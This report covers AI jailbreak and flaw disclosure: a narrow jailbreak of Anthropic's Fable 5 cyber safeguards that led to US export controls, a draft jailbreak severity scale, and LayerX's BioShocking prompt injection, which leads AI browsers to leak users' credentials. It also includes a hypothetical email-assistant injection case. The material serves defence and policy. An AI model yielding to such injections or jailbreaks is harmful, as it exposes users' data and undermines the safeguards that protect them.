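| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
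| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Two of these entries have good independent support. Willison published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute until it failed (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

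In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which may have made the repair harder if some of them worked on the safeguards.

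Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers that lawmakers had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially when users reach a model only through an API and never receive a copy.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on 13 June that officials had issued the order "reluctantly". He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model", according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking who recalled Anthropic's initial position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Axios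 that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

Sacks's account is second-hand. In the opening of his post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he attributes it to conversations with people inside and outside the government and presents it as "what I believe to be true". The other witnesses are anonymous, and each supports their own side. Outsiders can't settle the matter without a record of the calls.

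Anthropic did not withdraw the model within 90 minutes, since Willison could still use it at 9:01 that evening. It also argued from the start that the finding was minor. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Amodei told officials the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. An official waiting for a promise to act could easily have heard this as a refusal.

Whether Anthropic declined to make a repair is less certain. It took about two and a half weeks to release a new safeguard, so it could hardly have trained and tested one that afternoon. It also lacked the government's evidence. An Anthropic source told Axios that the 1 p.m. caller gave no details of the threat, and the company wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Postbird's engineers would have been in a similar position if Ines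 had told a regulator about her finding and it had demanded a fix without forwarding her email.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected. Axios later reported a considerably stronger claim from Anthropic, that it had received explicit approval. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June about reviewing advanced models, but The Decoder points out that Anthropic released Fable 5 before the review process existed. It is therefore unclear what form an approval would have taken.

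The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

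The scope of the order fits this explanation. It covered Mythos 5, which trusted partners already used with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was weak evidence about the risk of Mythos 5. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, suspected a different motive and pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the company's earlier disputes. Amazon's report set off the events of 12 June, but a similar report about another company's model might not have had the same result.

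### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report and discussed it publicly. She explained in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. She concluded that Fable 5 had done normal defensive work and that the finding should never have led to export controls.

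Her account supports Anthropic's claim that the tests had not exposed dangerous new vulnerabilities in real software. She is well qualified to judge, but her support is only partly independent because Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). iClarified (2026) reports that Andrew Morris, who founded the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the reported vulnerabilities were far from alarming, but it gives no sign that he had read the report.

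Anthropic's own description became less reassuring. On 12 June it mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its post of 30 June also mentioned code demonstrating an exploit. Such code can help defenders confirm that a weakness is real, but it also brings an attacker closer to a working attack. If Anthropic already knew about the code on 12 June, it should have mentioned it then.

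The company mainly argues that weaker models could do the same things. Its testers found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried also produced the same demonstration of the exploit, and the post names eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers.

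Anyone with the report could repeat the comparison, but no one has published an independent attempt. The comparison shows that other models could match the results in the report, but officials were worried about a broader question, and it does not show what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same jailbreak on harder code. Strong and weak models may both solve easy problems, so a test with easy problems can't reveal the difference between them. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no test on harder targets.

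Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor category.

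A later post from Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this. The company classifies finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, which matches most of Amazon's results. But it classifies developing exploits as high-risk and says it expects Fable 5 to block such work. The single demonstration therefore seems to be high-risk, unless Anthropic doesn't count a simple demonstration as exploit development.

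### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would be risky for an attacker, though, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days and uses it to investigate jailbreaks. The percentage also doesn't show how well variations of the technique would work, and OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak was weak against such variations.

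The change made defenders' work harder. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions censored in the days after the model came back. Moussouris had argued in June that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software, and in July she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

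There is little evidence from the government. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be striking if CAISI confirmed it, because the old safeguards were in place when the same department imposed the controls. Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement confirms the approval but not CAISI's opinion of the safeguards.

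Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) goes further and says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic did not claim this. Its post presents the figure as Anthropic's own and mentions CAISI only when discussing the general strength of the safeguards.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government might have argued more productively if they had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic announced in its 30 June post that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published the draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

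The score has four parts:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires results at the level of an expert, or a large saving of an expert's time, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. A score of 0 ends the process, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
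- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. It assumes that the attacker already has the instructions.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get those instructions. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

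The scorer adds the four numbers and converts the total into a level. Anthropic may not lower this level but may raise it, for example when no repair is likely soon or when the jailbreak has exposed an especially dangerous flaw in widely used software.

Two invented jailbreaks show how this works. The first, Lantern, makes a model point out an old flaw in a web server that every free scanner already detects. It works on the first attempt, and thousands of people have shared it online. The second, Quarry, took a research team four months to develop. It makes a model find serious unknown flaws in many kinds of software, including flaws that experts and other models miss. Anyone with the instructions can get it to work in one or two tries. The team has told only the vendor.

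| | Lantern | Quarry, reported privately | Quarry, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not needed | High | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | High | High |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 | Full score |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably high or critical | A higher total, and possibly a higher level |

Lantern might attract more attention than Quarry because anybody can try it and post a screenshot. The scale doesn't count attention, which is sensible because Lantern gives attackers nothing they didn't already have. By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct and complete. Officials might have disputed that, but a third party could have tested the claim.

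When the team publishes the instructions for Quarry, discoverability goes from zero to its maximum, so the jailbreak becomes more severe and its score rises, although the model and the technique stay the same. This gives researchers a reason to describe what a serious jailbreak can do without explaining how to do it, as LayerX did with its ChatGPT flaw. Publication doesn't change Lantern's score.

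If a vendor fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, the rule could also make a team that keeps its jailbreak secret wait longer for a fix than a team that posts the same jailbreak online. The vendor could avoid this by giving each private report two scores, one for its current severity and one for its severity once the technique is public, and using the second to set the deadline for a fix.

### How the scale differs from CVSS

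Security teams already have a standard severity score for flaws in ordinary software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic used this type of scale to rate the flaw that Guan found. The CVSS base score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access or help the attack requires, and how much it damages the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data.

| | CJS draft | CVSS base score |
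|---|---|---|
| Subject of the score | A way around a model's safeguards | A weakness in a product |
| Comparison with other tools | Central to the score | None |
| Effect of publishing the method | Raises the score | None, although optional threat ratings can take account of exploit code |
| Effect of better public tools | Can lower the score on a new assessment | None |
| Adjustment for circumstances | Upwards only | Optional ratings let users adjust up or down for their own systems |

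Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software, to illustrate the comparison with other tools. It would rate a jailbreak as severe if the jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. The vulnerability still has the maximum CVSS base score of 10, and a company that runs the unpatched software is in as much danger as before.

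Measuring the danger a jailbreak adds is reasonable when deciding whether to withdraw a model. But as companies release stronger models with weak safeguards, jailbreak scores will fall even as attackers become more capable. A vendor can also lower the score of a future jailbreak by releasing a capable model of its own, since Anthropic's comparison group included its own Opus 4.8. Someone should therefore track the total danger separately.

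Adding the four numbers can also rank a minor jailbreak above a dangerous one. A jailbreak with a small capability gain can still get points for being broad, easy and public, while one that gives an expert a single devastating result may score only on capability gain if it is narrow, difficult and secret. Anthropic can correct this by raising the jailbreak's level, provided that whoever does the scoring is willing to do so.

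### Outside criticism and the state of the draft

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on security practice, considers the four criteria a reasonable start but expects the scale to repeat some of CVSS's problems. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, though the scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether a particular company is exposed to it. The newsletter notes that the US government has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

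Resilient Cyber's main criticism of Anthropic's draft is that it doesn't account for how a model is deployed. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers could get the same score, although the second could do far more damage. The criticism is fair, but a model's developer often doesn't know what its customers have connected to the model. Customers would have to add that information, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most would, judging by their experience with CVSS.

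Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning a scale that rates their own products. The objection is strongest for capability gain, because one vendor's choice of comparison models can turn a serious score into a zero. The newsletter would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, called AIVSS. The newsletter's author discloses that he is one of its founding members. Anthropic is represented there too, so the two projects could still merge.

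In late November 2026, five months after the dispute, Anthropic's post still described the scale as an early draft and invited comments by email. But a scale that several competitors and governments are supposed to accept would probably take longer than five months anyway.

### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

Before Fable 5 returned, a researcher with a finding like Amazon's had no obvious programme to send it to. Under its June 2026 terms, Anthropic's general bug bounty on HackerOne covered the company's infrastructure and code but excluded jailbreaks, which Anthropic asked people to email to a separate address. Anthropic also ran a Model Safety Bug Bounty for universal jailbreaks, but by the company's account, Amazon's technique was much too narrow to qualify.

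On 30 June the company announced a third HackerOne programme, where security researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. It fills the gap because finders no longer have to show that a technique is universal. Jailbreaks that reveal Claude's system prompt do not count.

The two posts that mention the programme don't specify a reward, a response time or a rule on publication. Researchers should read the terms on HackerOne before submitting anything, because a confidentiality clause could prevent them from later telling another vendor or a government about the same technique. Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

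### When should a finder tell the government?

Amazon apparently told Anthropic first. That is the usual order in coordinated disclosure, and it makes sense for a jailbreak because the vendor controls the safeguards and can test a repair. But if Amazon's tests began with the public release on Tuesday, Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy raised the finding with officials, far less than the 60 or 90 days that many security researchers allow.

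There are good reasons to involve a government early in some cases. If a jailbreak let anyone attack power stations or banks, officials could warn the operators, whom an AI company may not know. Officials could also alert other vendors, since companies do not do this by default. A finder may also need a government's help when a vendor ignores a serious report, as Eurostar did with a minor one.

A government can also respond in ways that a coordinator such as CERT/CC cannot. In this case, it placed controls on a whole model because of one reported technique, and defenders lost access along with everyone else. Vendors may become reluctant to share early findings if they expect a 90-minute ultimatum. Companies could also misuse such reports against competitors, though nothing public shows that Amazon did, and it had a lot to lose because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

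Officials also need a realistic idea of what a repair can achieve. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around. Resilient Cyber describes a paper in which Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues mathematically that no finite set of safeguards can resist every prompt. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

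A finder who contacts a government should send it the same written report they send the vendor, at the same time or soon afterwards, and tell the vendor they have done so. On 12 June, the company and the officials would then at least have known they were discussing the same evidence. The severity scale could help a finder decide when contacting a government is necessary. A finder might notify the government at once about a critical jailbreak, give the vendor a few days to confirm a high-severity one, and leave less severe ones to the vendor.

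Anthropic has promised that when it identifies a "significant" jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards with them for independent testing. It does not define "significant" or say how many hours or days it will take. It has also promised government partners earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

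Trump's June order also provided for a vulnerability clearinghouse, which Anthropic has agreed to join. In July, Moussouris described the White House's launch of a federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check findings and prioritize repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle may be a suitable place to report software vulnerabilities that a jailbroken model finds. The jailbreak itself still has to be reported to the model's developer, because only the developer can change the safeguards.

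Export rules can also make reporting harder. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on controlling exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure and the handling of attacks. She spent years on a US expert group that eventually obtained exemptions for defenders. Without them, a researcher might need a licence to send a report to a vendor in another country.

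Other governments also have an interest in these reports. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and businesses in many countries lost access to the model on 12 June. Yet all of Anthropic's promises to notify officials appear in its plans for working with the US government. A jailbreak that threatens a bank in New York would probably threaten one in London as well, so the British authorities would need to know about it too.

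## How could reporting be made safer for researchers and work across vendors?

Only Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards, so Amazon knew which company to tell. When one attack works on several companies' products, the finder has to contact all of them, and each may respond differently. This happened to the security company LayerX with an attack it named BioShocking, which makes AI browsers ignore their safeguards and reveal a user's login details.

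### Six vendors' responses to BioShocking

LayerX tried the attack on five AI browsers and on Anthropic's Claude plugin for the Chrome browser, and it worked on all six. LayerX notified every vendor and later published the dates and outcomes:

| Vendor | Product | Reported | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed / ignored |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
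| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Anthropic | Claude plugin for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

This account comes from one side, a company that sells browser security. Infosecurity Magazine contacted the vendors for its 24 June article, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), but the article includes no replies from them.

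The short status labels also leave out a lot. Perplexity may have closed the report because it was a duplicate, it was out of scope or nobody could reproduce it. "Patch failed" implies that Anthropic accepted the problem and tried to fix it, and that LayerX then tested the fix, but LayerX doesn't say how many times. LayerX also doesn't date or describe OpenAI's fix, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI retrained the model, added a confirmation step or only blocked the test page.

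LayerX sent its report to Anthropic 98 days after it sent one to Perplexity, perhaps because it tested the Claude plugin later. The five other vendors were unlikely to warn Anthropic in the meantime, because AI companies don't share vulnerability reports with each other by default.

LayerX had reported the attack to Perplexity 247 days before Mascellino's article and to Anthropic 149 days before it, so every vendor had much more than the customary 90 days. LayerX then described the attack step by step, although by its own account only one of the six products had a working fix. Waiting longer might have achieved nothing, since three vendors hadn't answered in almost eight months, but a shorter description would still have been enough to warn their users.

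The six vendors could have used nearly the same fix. LayerX recommends that browsers ask for confirmation before reading data from a logged-in account, and that they let users limit what the agent may do in a session. A vendor could add either measure without understanding every detail of the attack.

Some flaws are the responsibility of more than one company, because the company that makes an AI browser may not make the model inside it. The model's developer can train the model to resist an attack, while the browser's maker can limit which accounts the browser can reach. A researcher who reports the flaw to only one of them may get a partial fix.

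### The 34-author proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a system for reporting such cases. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Longpre and Appel, who summarise the proposal, are mainly concerned with researchers who test a company's product without a contract, since a contractor already has permission and someone to report to.

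Under the proposal, these researchers would use a standard report, whose main contents were discussed earlier in connection with Ines. It would include tags to help a vendor decide what to repair first. If every vendor received the same information in the same order, it would be easier to recognise transferable flaws, the proposal's term for flaws likely to affect similar systems.

They ask each company to run a disclosure programme that accepts safety problems as well as security ones, lets people report anonymously, and lets them stay in touch while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw. An ordinary email address does not do this well. They also ask the company to publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action against those who follow them, and they supply legal wording that companies can copy.

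The final proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send the centre one report, and it would pass this to every organisation that could help, such as the model's developer, companies that build products with the model, and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set a publication date and consider requests for more time.

With such a centre, LayerX could have sent a single report in October 2025. Anthropic might have heard about the attack three months sooner, and all six vendors would have had the same deadline. The centre could also have asked OpenAI to delay any detailed announcement of its fix until the other vendors had released theirs. But it could not have made Fellou, Genspark or Sigmabrowser answer, and one slow vendor could hold up a warning to everyone's users. The centre would therefore need to publish on the agreed date even if some products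 were still vulnerable, and to name those products.

A law could put more pressure on vendors that don't respond to reports. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt a process for coordinated disclosure. But most of the act's duties apply only from December 2027, and a company can have a process and still handle a report badly.

### Who decides when the vendor and the finder disagree?

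Perplexity closed LayerX's report, and LayerX had nobody to appeal to. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had proposed a way to address this problem in 2024, a framework called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They want developers to expand the model card, a document that describes what a model is for, into a written standard for judging supposed flaws. An independent panel would settle disputes.

Organisers tested these ideas at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received a detailed card stating the model's purpose and scope, and submitted reports with statistical evidence through a dedicated platform. A panel ruled on disagreements. Longpre and colleagues say the event proved that outsiders can do structured testing at scale.

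It was a favourable setting, though, because all the participants had accepted the procedure in advance. A panel would be most useful against a vendor that closes reports without explanation, but that vendor has little reason to agree to one. Bug bounty platforms could perhaps require their customers to accept one.

### What the FLARE-AI form collects

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard report and part of the delivery system. Its designers first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. The longest form, from MITRE, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they urgently needed to know whether a reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included that question.

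The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes/no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does the report involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine the type of report. For example, a flaw that attackers could use but that hasn't yet caused harm is a vulnerability, while one that nobody would use deliberately is a hazard. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

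The reporter then sees only the relevant questions. The form has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them compulsory. This is a compromise between researchers, who said a long form would put them off, and vendors, who wanted more detail. When the reporter selects a product, the form displays the company's policies, so the reporter can identify the rule that the flaw may violate.

Suppose Ines finds that her attack on Postbird also works on a competitor, Mailwren, and tries it on another, Quillbox, both also made up. A shortened version of her report might look like this:

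| Field | Ines's entry |
|---|---|
| Has it caused harm? | No |
| Could someone misuse it? | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Systems | Postbird, Mailwren and Quillbox; model versions unknown |
| Access and location | Company websites, personal accounts, Ireland |
| Time of tests | 4 May 2026, 13:00 to 16:00 UTC |
| Description | An incoming email can make the assistant send the subject lines of other messages to a stranger |
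| Expected behaviour | The assistant sends nothing unless the user asks |
| Frequency | Postbird 12 of 20 attempts, Mailwren 7 of 20, Quillbox 0 of 20 |
| People affected | Users of the assistants and people who write to them |
| Severity | High for an individual, moderate for society |
| Policy possibly violated | Each company's promise to keep email private |
| Steps and evidence | Attached for the three vendors only; all test messages were invented |
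| Already reported to | Nobody |
| Publication plan | After the repairs, or on 2 August 2026 |

Ines should send the report to Quillbox too, because even after 20 failures, the attack's true success rate there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The results don't show that Postbird is less secure than Mailwren, since a difference between 12 and 7 successes could easily be due to chance. She should say so in the report, because a competitor might use the numbers in its advertising.

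### Where the report goes

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. Ines can download her report and send it herself, or select recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The software suggests recipients based on her answers, then sends the report to their official email addresses or directly to their systems. It is designed to give vendors the full technical details and public databases only what is safe to publish.

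The report is also available as a structured file that software can read. A vendor's system could send a report of a privacy flaw straight to the privacy team, and a converter can rearrange the fields to fit the format used by CERT/CC or another recipient.

Automatic delivery works only if the report's fields are filled in correctly. The sample file in the FLARE-AI paper describes an attack on OpenAI's ada and babbage models but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. OpenAI would still receive the report, but its software might send it to people who work on a different model. The sample also includes the reporter's email address, which anyone who wanted to stay anonymous would have to leave out.

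A researcher who reports through FLARE-AI could lose a bounty if the vendor pays only for reports that arrive through its own platform. Ines should check this first. She may have to fill in the vendor's form as well, which is the duplication FLARE-AI's designers wanted to avoid.

### How the designers tested it

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14 were academics. Some security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team revised the parts that confused them.

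Several small changes to the form were sensible. The early version required reporters to name the model, which forced people who didn't know it to guess, so the team added an "unknown" option. The team also changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original label made reporters sound as if they were admitting wrongdoing. It separated harm to an individual from harm to society, since a fault that does little harm in one conversation may do a great deal across millions.

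These sessions could show which questions are confusing, but not whether the form leads vendors to fix flaws sooner. The designers list that as future work, along with the form's effect on the number of reports and the time vendors need to process them. A trial could randomly assign researchers to use FLARE-AI or the vendors' own forms, then compare how many reports from each group the vendors can reproduce.

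There is little evidence so far that the system has been used in practice. The 2026 paper offers a public demonstration and states that several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the system. It does not give the number of reports sent or an example of a vendor fixing a flaw because of a report. Most of the people consulted worked for North American or European organisations, so the form may suit researchers and vendors elsewhere less well.

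### Legal risks for researchers

A better reporting form won't help researchers who fear legal action if they submit it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act creates a similar offence. Ines used her own accounts, but Mailwren could argue that it had authorised her only to manage her email, not to attack the assistant.

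Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne asked the department to explain how this policy applies to AI. It is unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a hiring model for discrimination, since that person may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher.

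Copyright law creates another risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Longpre and colleagues describe the exemptions for security research as limited. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers had described came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

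That control comes largely from contracts. A company's terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and Longpre and Appel point out that a broad reading of either term could cover ordinary testing. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) wrote that companies' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

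A researcher is more likely to lose an account than to face a trial. In his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies and that they also worry about hurting their chances of being hired there. Companies give some people explicit permission through selective access programmes, but he argues that this leaves an unbalanced group doing the research. An accusation of blackmail, like the one Eurostar allegedly made, would frighten a student without a lawyer much more than it would a security firm.

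### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour removes some of these risks. HackerOne defines the term as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over that research. The authorisation matters as much as the promise because it makes the research much harder to describe as unauthorised access.

| Risk | What the vendor can promise | What remains |
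|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse law | Permission to test, and no lawsuit | Prosecutors make their own decisions |
| Copyright law | Permission to get around its own technical measures | Other owners' rights |
| Terms of service | An exemption for research | Tests outside the stated rules |
| Account bans | No suspension for permitted tests | Automated systems may not recognise a researcher |
| Illegal material | Nothing | The researcher's full liability |

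A vendor's promise not to sue researchers doesn't necessarily stop it from suspending their accounts, so the vendor should address accounts separately. A researcher's jailbreak attempts look just like an attacker's to an automated monitor. A vendor could register test accounts in advance, or at least let researchers quickly appeal a suspension to a person.

A safe harbour promise also binds only the company that makes it. In its own safe harbour, GitHub warns researchers that "we cannot bind any third party" and advises them to ask before doing anything that might fall outside its rules. This limit matters for flaws that several vendors share. To test the five browsers and the Claude plugin safely, LayerX would have needed a promise from each of the six vendors, and possibly from the developers of the models they use.

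Passing reports between vendors can therefore expose the researcher to legal action. If Postbird forwards Ines's report to Mailwren, Mailwren receives written evidence that she attacked its product without permission. GitHub handles this well. Before sharing the substance of a report with an affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets the company to commit to not taking legal action, and it does not identify the researcher. A coordination centre could require the same commitment from every company that wants to receive reports.

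### Protections in late 2026

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept that commitment. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged safety research or gave researchers firm protection. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024.

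HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour in January, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It extends the company's existing safe harbour for security research to AI testing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it also builds on the Justice Department's policy. With standard wording, researchers should not have to interpret a different promise for each company.

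The safe harbour protects researchers only where an organisation has adopted it. According to HackerOne's documentation, each programme still covers only the products it lists. A researcher who finds the safe harbour on a company's page should therefore check that the company has listed its chatbot as well as its website.

The largest developers have opened some kinds of testing to outsiders. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of reliable prompt injections, and Anthropic has a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These programmes improve on the situation Stanford HAI described, but they are narrower than a general safe harbour. A researcher who wants to measure political bias can't assume that permission to test for prompt injection covers the work. Bounty terms can also restrict publication, as Uzonyi found at OpenAI, so researchers who are promised protection from lawsuits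 may have to keep their findings private.

Before testing, Ines should save a dated copy of each vendor's safe harbour and terms of service. If a vendor's two documents conflict, she should ask the vendor in writing which one applies. This is a lot of work for an unpaid volunteer testing three products, which is a good argument for vendors to use common wording.

### Would easier reporting produce too many weak reports?

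Vendors already receive many reports they can't use, and a form that reaches several vendors at once could make this worse. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that people might submit the same flaw repeatedly with slightly different prompts. The researchers suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of by identical text.

Having one centre check reports before they reach vendors can save time. Suppose researchers send 1,000 reports a month, each naming six vendors, and only 50 are sound. If a check takes half an hour and every vendor checks every report it receives, the vendors spend 3,000 hours. If a centre checks the reports first and forwards only the sound ones, the centre spends 500 hours and the vendors 150. FLARE-AI delivers reports without this first check, so it would need a coordinator to screen them to save this time. The centre would also reject some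 sound reports by mistake. If it were the only route to vendors, all six would then miss the flaw, whereas a mistake by one vendor would affect only that vendor. Researchers should therefore remain free to contact vendors directly.

### Could shared reports help attackers?

A central collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, a risk FLARE-AI's designers acknowledge. Not storing reports avoids that risk, but every recipient still has a copy. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six recipients and 11% with twelve.

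The sender can reduce the danger by sending less detail at first. A notice to Fellou could have said that a malicious web page might obtain a user's credentials and recommended a confirmation step. LayerX could have held back the working demonstration until someone at Fellou replied and proved that they worked on security. Vendors that answered would have lost perhaps a day, and full instructions would not have sat unread in three inboxes. A centre could use the draft severity scale for jailbreaks to help decide which reports need this treatment.

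### When is a shared flaw fixed?

There is no agreed test for whether a fix is complete, which causes more trouble when several vendors are involved. Ines's 20-attempt retest had about a 36% chance of missing an attack that still worked 5% of the time. If six vendors each left the attack working at that rate and faced the same retest, on average about two would pass despite their incomplete fixes.

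A stricter test helps, but the number of attempts on each product has to increase with the number of vendors. If the finder makes 59 attempts on each product, as Ines needed for one, the chance that at least one of the six incomplete repairs passes is still about 26%. Reducing that to 5% would take 93 attempts on each product, or 558 in total. A program could run them in an afternoon if the vendors permitted automated testing.

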